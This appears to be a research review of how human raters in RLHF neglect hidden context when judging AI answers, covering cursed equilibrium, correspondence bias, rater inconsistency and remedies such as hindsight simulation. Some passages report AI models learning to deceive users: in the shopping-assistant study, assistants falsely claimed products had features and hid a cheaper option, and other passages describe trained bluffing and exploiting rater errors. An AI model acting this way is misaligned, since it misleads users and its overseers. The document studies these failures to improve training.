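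People who had seen the crash had a stronger preference for cautious driving than people who had seen the car drive well (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. In random pairs with one person from each group, the person who had seen the crash would be the more cautious one 31 percentage points more often than the less cautious one. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence, so the effect on ordinary, less certain judgments is unknown.

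In Dandekar and colleagues' simulations, an agent crossed a grid with a goal and a cliff, and training usually went better when the simulated rater had correct beliefs about the agent's control over its moves. When the agent moved at random half the time, it scored −7.36 on average if trained on labels from a rater who knew this, and −8.45 if the rater assumed perfect control. But when the agent moved at random a tenth of the time, it scored higher with the rater who assumed perfect control (3.11) than with the one who knew the truth (1.47).

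Beliefs about a chatbot can also change how much people learn from it. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), some participants read a short message implying that ChatGPT was biased against their party. Talking to the chatbot then corrected their mistaken beliefs 28% less than it did for participants who had read a neutral message, even though the researchers had instructed the chatbot to stay truthful. The researchers measured changes in belief, not ratings, but a rater who distrusts a model might discount its answers in a similar way.

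A false belief about the model's habits can reverse the effect of χ. Suppose a rater thinks the badly matched model is well matched, so that it is confident 90% of the time when its answer has support and 30% of the time when it doesn't. People may carry over this belief from human experts. AISI notes that non-experts can judge how trustworthy an expert's message is from surface features such as tone or confidence, and asks whether AI models give similar signals. The table shows how likely each rater thinks a confident answer is to have support. The true figure is 33%.

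| χ | Rater who knows the model's habits | Rater who thinks it is well matched |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 71% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |

Cursedness hurts an informed rater but helps a misinformed one, because a rater who infers little from an answer is less misled by a false idea of what it means. The misinformed rater might not discover the mistake by counting confident answers, because the badly matched model is confident 54% of the time overall, the same rate as a model that is confident 80% of the time with support and 15% without.

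Analysts can still use the cursed formula here if they replace the true habits with the rater's beliefs about them, much as Lang and Forré's belief models would allow. But they then have to measure those beliefs, and χ alone no longer predicts whether the rater will overrate or underrate an answer.

### Crediting the writer with the assignment

Since χ runs from 0 to 1, a cursed rater's belief always lies between the prior and the correct posterior. But people sometimes update past the correct posterior, or change their minds when they have learned nothing. A classic example is *correspondence bias*, the tendency to explain what people do by their character or opinions even when the situation accounts for it.

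In *The Attribution of Attitudes* (Jones and Harris, 1967), 51 students read a short exam essay for or against Fidel Castro's Cuba and estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against) to 70 (strongly in favour). Some learned that the writer had chosen the side, and others that the exam question had specified it.

| | Pro-Castro essay | Anti-Castro essay | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
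| Writer chose the side | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| Exam question dictated the side | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |

If every student writes what the question demands, the students pool, and a dictated essay reveals nothing about its writer's opinion. The last difference should then be zero for a Bayesian reader and for a cursed reader with any χ, but it was half as large as when writers chose freely.

Jones and Harris considered several other explanations. One was that readers had missed the instruction. But in a second experiment, which used debate speeches, participants correctly reported that the speaker had very little choice, and the gap was still 17.6 points. Readers might also have thought that only a sympathiser could come up with good pro-Castro arguments, which would make the essay real evidence of the writer's views. In a third experiment, listeners heard speeches about racial segregation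 and were told that the speaker had received ready-made arguments for both sides. They still attributed the speech's position to the speaker. A later replication in *The Social Explanatory Styles Questionnaire*, using essays on affirmative action, found a gap of 0.84 standard deviations when the writer had no choice and 2.0 when the writer did.

Readers did take some account of the instructions. When a debater wrote a balanced speech despite an adviser's order to oppose Castro, readers put the debater's attitude at about 40, compared with 33 when the order had been to support Castro. In the first experiment, readers disagreed most about writers who had to defend Castro. The variance of those estimates was more than eight times the next largest, so the average combines the estimates of people who largely discounted the essay and others who took it at face value.

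Edwards and Edwards (2022), in *Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?*, repeated the design with a humanoid robot. They showed 231 US adults a one-minute speech for or against medical marijuana, given by either a person or the robot. When someone else had assigned the position, the attitudes viewers attributed to the human speaker differed by 1.3 points on a 7-point scale between the two speeches. For the robot, they differed by 3.2 points, almost the same as when it had supposedly chosen the position itself (3.3). It is less clear that viewers were wrong about the robot, because a viewer who doubts that robots have private opinions could reasonably take its "true" attitude to be whatever its programmers made it say.

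Neglecting the instruction a writer was given can be enough to make people read too much into a text. Suppose 20% of students support Castro. A third of students are told to write a pro-Castro essay, a third are told to write an anti-Castro essay, and the rest write what they think. Overall, supporters write a pro-Castro essay two times in three, and opponents one time in three. A reader who applies these averages to a pro-Castro essay whose writer had no choice will raise the probability that the writer supports Castro from 20% to 33%, when it should stay at 20%.

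This resembles cursedness because the reader replaces exact behaviour with an average, but the average is over a visible instruction, whereas CSE averages over hidden types. A rater who can see that a system prompt demands brevity may still take a terse answer as a sign of an unhelpful model, and explaining that error requires a theory other than CSE. If the system prompt is hidden, correspondence bias would probably enlarge the error that CSE predicts, since a rater who attributes terseness to the model's character gives even less weight to a possible instruction.

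The evidence from *Inflated Applicants* suggests that people can neglect context even when it is fully explained. Participants bet on contestants in an estimation task after seeing the contestants' performance and the grading criteria, and learning that the criteria were arbitrary. Of 156 participants, 82% picked more contestants with lenient grades than with strict ones. However, the contestants they chose did only slightly worse in the next round than those with the most accurate earlier estimates, getting 3.56 out of 10 right compared with 3.67.

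### Strong and weak evidence

People also over-infer when evidence is weak. In the main part of an experiment in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) had 500 people judge which of two equally likely states was true after seeing one signal of known accuracy. If a signal is right 75% of the time, the correct belief that the state it points to is true is 75%. People shifted their beliefs too far when accuracy was below 60% and not far enough when it was above about 67%.

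Augenblick and colleagues explain this by people's imprecise sense of how strong evidence is. Write $S = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ for the strength of a signal with accuracy $p$. On average, people acted as if the strength were

$$\hat S = 0.88\, S^{0.76}$$

The table converts this formula into beliefs, and then into the χ that an analyst would infer from them.

| Accuracy of the signal (also the correct belief) | Belief under the fitted formula | Implied χ |
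|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51.9% | −0.9 |
| 55% | 56.5% | −0.3 |
| 64% | 64.1% | 0.0 |
| 75% | 72.0% | 0.1 |
| 90% | 83.2% | 0.2 |

If raters treat AI outputs in the same way, the sign of their error will depend on how revealing the output is. If a model writes an answer slightly more often in contexts where it fits badly, a cursed rater would overrate the answer, but a rater who reads too much into weak evidence would underrate it. Both would infer too little from an answer that reveals its context almost completely. No single χ describes this pattern, so an analyst would need something like the power formula above, in which the same mechanism produces both over-reaction to weak evidence and under-reaction to strong evidence.

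This experiment does not contradict the claim that people neglect what others' actions reveal, because its signals were abstract and no other player chose them. Someone could over-react to weak signals in general and still discount those that come from another player. But most of the evidence for cursedness comes from games in which actions are quite informative. In the dirty faces game, which yielded a χ of 1.00, a player should be able to infer from the other player's waiting that their own face is dirty, so that estimate is a poor guide to how people treat a faint hint in an AI's wording.

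Higher stakes may not remove the pattern. Augenblick and colleagues found signs of it in more than 5 million sports-betting transactions and in prices for stock-index options. Prices moved too much when the event was far off and each piece of news meant little, and they moved too little when it was close. Participants in the experiment did make smaller errors in both directions as they gained experience.

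### Stable judgments

If χ is fixed, a rater who sees the same answer twice should give it about the same score. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They chose the same side 68% of the time overall, 74% when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% when they had first called it slightly better.

Ordinary noise could explain this. A rater who picks a given answer with probability $q$ each time, and never declares a tie, makes the same choice twice with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, which is 68% when $q$ is 80%. The Bradley-Terry formula already allows for this much noise, which would not change the predicted error in the values a reward model learns.

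Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that much of the inconsistency in ratings is more than noise. They distinguish weak or unstable preferences from *non-attitudes*, which are answers people without an opinion give because someone asked. In the PRISM dataset, they found 683 pairs of similar exchanges in which the same person had rated both. The two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of the pairs. One participant rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a standard greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

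Changes in χ could hardly cause this. A routine greeting reveals almost nothing about a hidden context, and its quality barely depends on one, so a rater should value it about equally at any χ. If the participant had no preference, cursedness had nothing to distort, and a model of such ratings has to start with how people answer questions they have no opinion about. But the other answers on the screen may be part of the explanation, since a greeting might look worse beside a livelier one.

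Ghafouri and colleagues also studied PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a prompt is. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of the same request. Ratings of equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. The less consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13 points lower on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

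Random errors that average out would not produce such a difference between consistent and inconsistent raters. The scale may be a cause, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Whatever the cause, a developer who filters raters for consistency may also be selecting stricter raters, which would shift harm ratings in one direction regardless of the raters' χ.

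Working conditions might also shift judgments. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that people under prolonged stress, for instance from reading about abuse or suicide, come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. If a fraction $f$ of labels come from raters in this state, and the state raises the chance of preferring such an answer by $\delta$, the average preference shifts by $f\delta$. With $f = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.15$, an even split between two answers becomes 53 to 47. The reward model's score gap then grows by 0.12, and with a penalty weight of 0.1, the trained model's odds of giving the validating answer over its rival are multiplied by 3.3.

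Hiring more raters would not remove the shift if they work under the same conditions. The shift can also be hard to detect. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the data contain only about as much information as ratings from 48 independent raters.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report no data from raters. They propose auditing a model with 200 prompts, 50 each about trauma, loneliness, neutral facts and borderline safety questions, and measuring how its answers handle emotion. They predict that excessive validation will appear mostly in answers about distress, not in all answers as general warmth. They acknowledge that training data or deliberate design could also produce this pattern. Their most direct prediction, that a rater's taste for validation grows with exposure to distressing material, can be tested only with developers' private records.

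The framework describes a change in what raters value, not in χ. If stress instead made raters think less carefully about hidden context, χ would rise and the predicted error would grow without changing sign. Either change could alter a model's answers, so an auditor who saw only the outputs could not tell which had occurred.

### Different raters, one reward model

Raters' values of χ probably differ, but the average may be all that matters when choices are noisy. If half of raters have a χ of 0 and half have a χ of 1, the badly matched model's confident answer beats the stock hedge 48.4% of the time. If all raters have a χ of 0.5, it wins 48.3% of the time. These figures assume that one unit of believed value counts as one unit of score. If it counts as ten, choices are much more consistent, and the confident answer wins 46% of the time with the mixed group and 34% with the uniform one.

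A theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues describes what a reward model learns from raters who differ. An answer's *Borda count* is the average probability that it beats the other answers:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible answers and $p(a,b)$ is the share of comparisons in which raters choose $a$ over $b$. By the theorem, standard preference learning scores $a$ above $b$ exactly when $a$ has the higher Borda count. This assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model flexible enough to fit any set of scores. If all raters follow the same Bradley-Terry formula, the Borda order matches the order of their believed values, but otherwise the two can differ.

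Suppose 60% of raters have a χ of 0 and 40% have a χ of 1, and each always picks the answer they value more. They compare the stock hedge, the badly matched model's confident answer, and a padded confident answer from a second model. The second model behaves the same way but has separate documents, and the padding makes its answer worth 0.1 less in every context.

| Answer | Value if χ = 0 | Value if χ = 1 | Average win rate against the other two |
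|---|---|---|---|
| Stock hedge | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| Confident answer | −0.33 | 0.20 | 70% |
| Padded confident answer | −0.43 | 0.10 | 20% |

The reward model ranks the confident answer first, even though most raters correctly prefer the hedge and raters value the confident answer at −0.12 on average, below the hedge's 0. The confident answer ranks first because raters always prefer it to its padded version. The hedge would have ranked first without the padded answer, or if every rater had the average χ of 0.4. Differences between raters can therefore reverse the reward model's ranking of the two answers. The ranking also depends on which other answers the developer includes and, since developers rarely choose pairs uniformly at random, on how often raters see each pair.

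Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this voting rule gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. In the example, the careful raters dislike both the padded answer and the plain confident one, but they could falsely claim to prefer the padded one. The confident answer's average win rate would then fall to 40% and the padded one's would rise to 50%, leaving the hedge in first place with 60%, as the careful raters want.

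The theorem shows that raters have this incentive, but it doesn't show that they act on it. A contractor who is one of many and doesn't know how the others vote has little to gain from doing so. But a rater who cares more about the trained model than about the comparison on the screen does not fit the earlier game, where the rater's payoff is the quality of the answer they pick. CSE could represent this rater with a different payoff, but the analyst would also have to include the other raters as players.

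## Measuring the neglect and correcting for it

A developer who wants to correct for neglect can't measure its strength from ordinary preference labels. Suppose a model is confident 90% of the time when its documents support an answer and 30% of the time when they don't. A rater reads a confident answer and puts the chance that the documents support it at 62.5%. If the rater thinks documents support half of all answers, the correct belief is 75%, and a χ of 0.5 explains the shortfall. But a rater who reasons perfectly and thinks documents support only 35.7% of answers would also report 62.5%. Every prior between 35.7% and 62.5% fits that report with some χ between 0 and 1.

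A label carries even less information than a stated belief. As before, let a supported confident answer be worth 1, an unsupported one −1 and the stock hedge 0. The table describes four raters who all choose the confident answer over the hedge 56% of the time. The last column shows how many units of score each unit of value adds, so a low number means erratic choices.

| Rater | Prior | χ | Value of an unsupported answer | Consistency |
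|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursed | 50% | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |
| Pessimistic about the documents | 35.7% | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Strict about unsupported answers | 50% | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| Erratic | 50% | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |

More labels of the same kind would only measure the 56% more precisely. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive bounds for the related problem of predicting what an agent will do in new settings from its past behaviour alone.

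### An experiment that separates the explanations

This is a proposed design, and its predicted results are illustrative. In every group, documents support half of the answers. The experimenter tells participants this, as well as how often the model is confident in each context.

The main group rates the model just described, which is confident 60% of the time overall. A comparison group rates a model that is also confident 60% of the time, but equally often with and without support. Its confidence reveals nothing, so a rater's belief after reading a confident answer is simply their prior, whatever their χ. The cursed rater reports 50% and the pessimist 35.7%. With the prior known, χ follows from the main group's reports:

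$$\chi = \frac{\text{correct belief} - \text{reported belief}}{\text{correct belief} - \text{prior}} = \frac{0.75 - 0.625}{0.75 - 0.5} = 0.5$$

A third group of raters sees whether the documents support each answer. These raters don't have to infer anything, so their choices show how much they mind unsupported answers and how erratically they choose. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the confident answer would win.

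| Rater | Main group | Confidence uninformative | Context shown, supported | Context shown, unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursed | 56 | 50 | 73 | 27 |
| Pessimistic | 56 | 43 | 73 | 27 |
| Strict | 56 | 38 | 73 | 12 |
| Erratic | 56 | 50 | 62 | 38 |

No two rows match, so choices alone could in principle separate these raters, but stated beliefs would need far fewer people. If stated beliefs have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, about 31 people per group give an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 50% and 35.7% at the 5% significance level. Detecting the gap between 50% and 43% from one choice per person takes about 770 people per group.

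A rater who under-reacts to all evidence would also look cursed. To rule this out, the experimenter could replace the answer with a light that only the rater sees, which comes on 90% of the time with support and 30% without. Under cursed sequential equilibrium (CSE), people learn fully from private information, so a cursed rater would now report 75%, while one who under-reacts to all evidence would still report 62.5%.

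The experimenter should also ask participants how often the model is confident in each context, because the answers help show whether cursed people hold a false belief or neglect a true one. Someone who answers "75% and 45%" and then reasons perfectly will also report 62.5%. The first two figures are the blended rates that CSE's definition assigns to a rater with χ at 0.5. Someone who correctly answers "90% and 30%" and still reports 62.5% is neglecting what they know.

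A last group tests CSE against sequential cursed equilibrium (SCE). These raters set a score for confident answers before reading any, and then score a real one. The correct score is 0.5. With cursedness at one half, both theories predict an advance score of 0.25. CSE predicts that raters will also give the real answer 0.25, while SCE predicts that they will raise their score to 0.5. The experimenter should ask for a score, because asking "If the answer is confident, how likely is support?" might prompt the inference being tested. People might also revise their scores because a real answer is more vivid than an imagined one. Repeating the task with the model whose confidence is uninformative would reveal this, since neither theory predicts a revision there.

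### Working back from what the rater believed

Lang and Forré work out when a developer who knows what raters believed can recover what they value. Let $\lambda_\omega(\xi)$ be the true strength of feature $\omega$ in a course of events $\xi$, and $\epsilon_\omega(o)$ the strength the rater believes it has after seeing an observation $o$. If $R_\omega$ is how much the rater values the feature, then the true value and the rater's feedback are

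$$G(\xi) = \sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(\xi)\,R_\omega, \qquad G_{\mathcal O}(o) = \sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega(o)\,R_\omega$$

Both equations use the same weights $R_\omega$, so a developer who knows the belief strengths can solve the second for the weights and substitute them into the first.

In one example, a child called Alice gives four stories scores of −3, 1, 0 and 4. The developer knows how much rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moralising she perceives in each. With four scores and four unknown weights, there is only one solution. Alice dislikes rule-breaking (−2) and moralising (−1), and likes non-linear storytelling (2) and scariness (1).

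Some feedback is compatible with several value functions. Suppose an evaluator scores four blocks of code and misses a security vulnerability in one of them. The evaluator believes none of the code has a vulnerability, so the scores can't show how bad the evaluator thinks vulnerabilities are, or even whether the evaluator dislikes them. Lang and Forré call the set of differences that feedback can't settle the *ambiguity*. It consists of the value functions produced by weights that would leave all feedback unchanged.

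The ambiguity disappears if the features of every possible course of events can be written as a weighted sum of the feature beliefs that some observations produce. In the code example, it is enough to add one block with a vulnerability that the evaluator notices, even though they still miss the other vulnerability. Prior knowledge can also remove ambiguity. If the developer knows that a child's weight on scariness is always the opposite of their weight on moral lessons, three of Alice's scores are enough.

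A cursed rater fits into this framework through the belief strengths, though Lang and Forré don't discuss cursedness. Let the two features be "confident and supported" and "confident and unsupported", with weights $R_s$ and $R_u$. After a confident answer, the believed strengths are $b$ and $1-b$, where $b$ is the usual mix of the prior and the correct posterior. For the cursed rater in the experiment, $b$ is 0.625 in the main group and 0.5 where confidence is uninformative. (What the rater knows about the model counts as part of the observation.) The rater scores the two answers at 0.25 and 0, so

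$$0.625R_s + 0.375R_u = 0.25, \qquad 0.5R_s + 0.5R_u = 0$$

which gives the true weights, 1 and −1. A developer who assumed perfect inference would put 0.75 and 0.25 in the first equation and get 0.5 and −0.5, concluding that the rater cares half as much about support as they really do. If the rater were fully cursed, $b$ would be 0.5 in both groups and the two equations would be identical. The developer would then have to vary how often the documents support an answer, or show the rater the context.

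Knowing every rater's beliefs exactly is unrealistic, so Lang and Forré relax that requirement. A belief model *covers* the true one if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true one can. If a covering model leaves no ambiguity, any weights in it that fit the feedback give the right values, even if its features aren't the ones the rater has in mind. But a covering model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one, and may leave more if it is more flexible.

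They illustrate this with a hand that presses a button on a two-by-two grid, watched from below. The rater doesn't care whether the scene is mirrored. A model that distinguishes mirror-image positions still recovers the rater's values if it gives those positions equal rewards. Without that restriction, the model could reward pressing the button in one position and punish it in the mirror image, and the rater's feedback would never reveal the mistake.

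For practical use, Lang and Forré suggest building the covering model from a large AI model's internal representations. One version of the model reads everything that happened, and another stands in for the rater. The developer fits weights to the rater's feedback using the stand-in's representations, then applies those weights to the fully informed version's representations. If the rater only lacks information, the stand-in can be the same model shown only what the rater saw. If the rater also understands less than the model, they suggest prompting the model to think like a typical evaluator or using a version from earlier in its training.

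The paper is theoretical, with no experiments, and it describes the stand-in as the most speculative part of the proposal. A capable model that sees only the output might infer the context better than a cursed rater did, so the stand-in has to reproduce the rater's neglect as well as their limited view. Another difficulty is that pairwise choices fix the rater's scores only up to a constant, and with ordinary AI representations that constant can distort the recovered values.

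### Rating after the outcome

Another approach is to let raters see how things turned out before they judge. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that ratings given straight after a conversation depend on the user's expectations, which the AI can inflate. In their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, a simulator predicts what the user would do next and what would result, and the evaluator sees that outcome before judging the AI. The simulator can make mistakes, but if it determines the facts without reading the AI's answer, the AI gains nothing by distorting that answer.

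Their main test used a shopping assistant. A customer needs some feature, such as 8K resolution, and chooses among three products whose details only the assistant can see. Buying a product without the feature is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. Buying a product with the feature is worth the lowest price among such products divided by the price paid. Llama-3.1-70B, a language model, played the customers, simulated the outcomes and supplied 10,000 preference labels per task for training. The table gives results for a smaller model, Llama-2-7B, trained as the assistant. Both measures run from −1 to 1.

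| Training method | When the evaluator judged | Satisfaction | True value to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model and reinforcement learning | Straight away | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reward model and reinforcement learning | After the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Direct preference optimisation | Straight away | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Direct preference optimisation | After the outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

The models trained on immediate judgments learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When the small assistant model simulated the outcomes instead of the large one, the true value under reinforcement learning was still 0.12.

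Liang and colleagues then tested two trained versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people, each of whom dealt with one assistant in one shopping scenario.

| Measure | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained on judgments after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
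| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Participants' immediate ratings were almost the same for the two assistants, although one was much worse. This doesn't show that the participants were cursed, because nobody had told them how often either assistant made false claims. Someone who reasoned perfectly could have been just as satisfied at first.

An AI produced the training labels, so the results depend on whether people would have given similar ones. In a separate check with 10 scenarios and 30 people per scenario, the AI's preference matched the human majority every time. This is encouraging, but with only 10 scenarios, the true agreement rate could plausibly be as low as about 70%.

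Hindsight also leaves some information hidden. Liang and colleagues report a case in which a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The assistant trained with hindsight recommended one at $950 and said it was the only suitable option, although another suitable one cost $770. In training, the evaluator had learned the outcome only for the product the customer bought, so nothing exposed the omission. Some hidden context never shows up in outcomes. For example, if a system prompt asked for brevity, what happens to the user afterwards may not reveal that the developer wanted a short answer.

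### What each remedy needs to know

| Remedy | What the developer needs | If χ varies between raters | If the model changes during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show raters the context | A record of the context that raters can read and use | Little effect | Labels stay valid if the reward model also sees the context |
| Tell raters how the model behaves | The model's current habits in each context | More cursed raters benefit less | The description goes out of date |
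| Ask for ratings after the outcome | Real or simulated outcomes that reveal the answer's quality | Little effect if the outcome settles the question | The model may learn to exploit what the outcomes leave out |
| Correct the ratings statistically | χ, the prior, and the answer's quality in each context | A single χ overcorrects some raters and undercorrects others | Old labels go out of date, and χ may have changed |

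Showing raters the context means they don't have to infer it, which can help even if the reward model never sees the context. For the badly matched model, whose confident answers have support only a third of the time, raters who saw the documents would choose a confident answer over the hedge 73% of the time when it had support and 27% when it didn't. Averaged over all its confident answers, that is 42%, from which a reward model would learn a score of −0.31, close to the correct −0.33. But this score is right only while the share of confident answers with support stays the same. If the reward model sees the documents too, it can learn separate values of 1 for supported answers and −1 for unsupported ones, which stay correct when that share changes. This remedy fails if the documents are confidential, or if they are too long for raters to read in the time they have, as the stories were for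 many of Wen and colleagues' evaluators.

Raters who are told how the model behaves may still neglect that information when they judge an answer. A rater with χ at 0.5 who knows the badly matched model's habits still puts the chance of support at 47% instead of 33%. Giving raters the result of the inference may work better, for example "One in three of this model's confident answers has support." That figure needs frequent updating. In the earlier bluffing example, one round of training raised the bluffing rate from 20% to 58%, which would lower the share of confident answers with support from 77% to 53%. An AI system can also learn any predictable error that remains, which is the condition for Friedl and colleagues' result about systems that predict their evaluator's verdict instead of the truth.

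A statistical correction reverses the formula for a cursed rater's valuation. If $V_\chi$ is the value a rater places on an answer, the value they would have reached by correct inference is

$$V_{\text{post}} = \frac{V_\chi - \chi\,V_{\text{prior}}}{1-\chi}$$

With χ at 0.5, a rater values the badly matched model's confident answer at −0.07. The answer is worth 0.2 under the prior, so the formula returns the correct value of −0.33. Dividing by $1-\chi$ also multiplies random error by 2 when χ is 0.5 and by 5 when it is 0.8. The formula has no solution for a fully cursed rater because the rating does not reflect the inference at all.

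A wrong estimate of χ can do more harm than no correction. If the developer assumes 0.5 and the rater's χ is really 0.8, the corrected value is −0.01, which is too lenient. If the rater's χ is really 0, as SCE implies for answers that people have read, the correction turns an accurate −0.33 into −0.87. If the developer has the right average χ, these errors cancel out across raters for numerical scores, but they need not for choices, where differences between raters can change the ranking that a reward model learns.

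A more basic weakness of the correction is that calculating $V_{\text{prior}}$ requires the answer's quality in each context, which the developer would normally learn by showing the context to raters. A developer who can do this for every answer has little use for χ. The correction is more useful when showing the context is possible but expensive, so that the developer has to use a small sample of fully informed ratings to correct a much larger number of ordinary ones.

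Even with accurate ratings, a reward model can become outdated as the model it trains changes. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) tests corrections for repeated rounds of RLHF. On 59 adversarial prompts, a model trained with one correction beat a model trained the standard way 43 times and lost 13 times. A variant that doesn't need to know the answers' true quality won 21 times and lost 17, a difference that chance could easily explain. It estimates where the reward model's scores are overconfident, and it got the direction of the error right 93% of the time. Raters' neglect is harder to detect this way, because a reward model can fit cursed labels perfectly and still have the wrong values.
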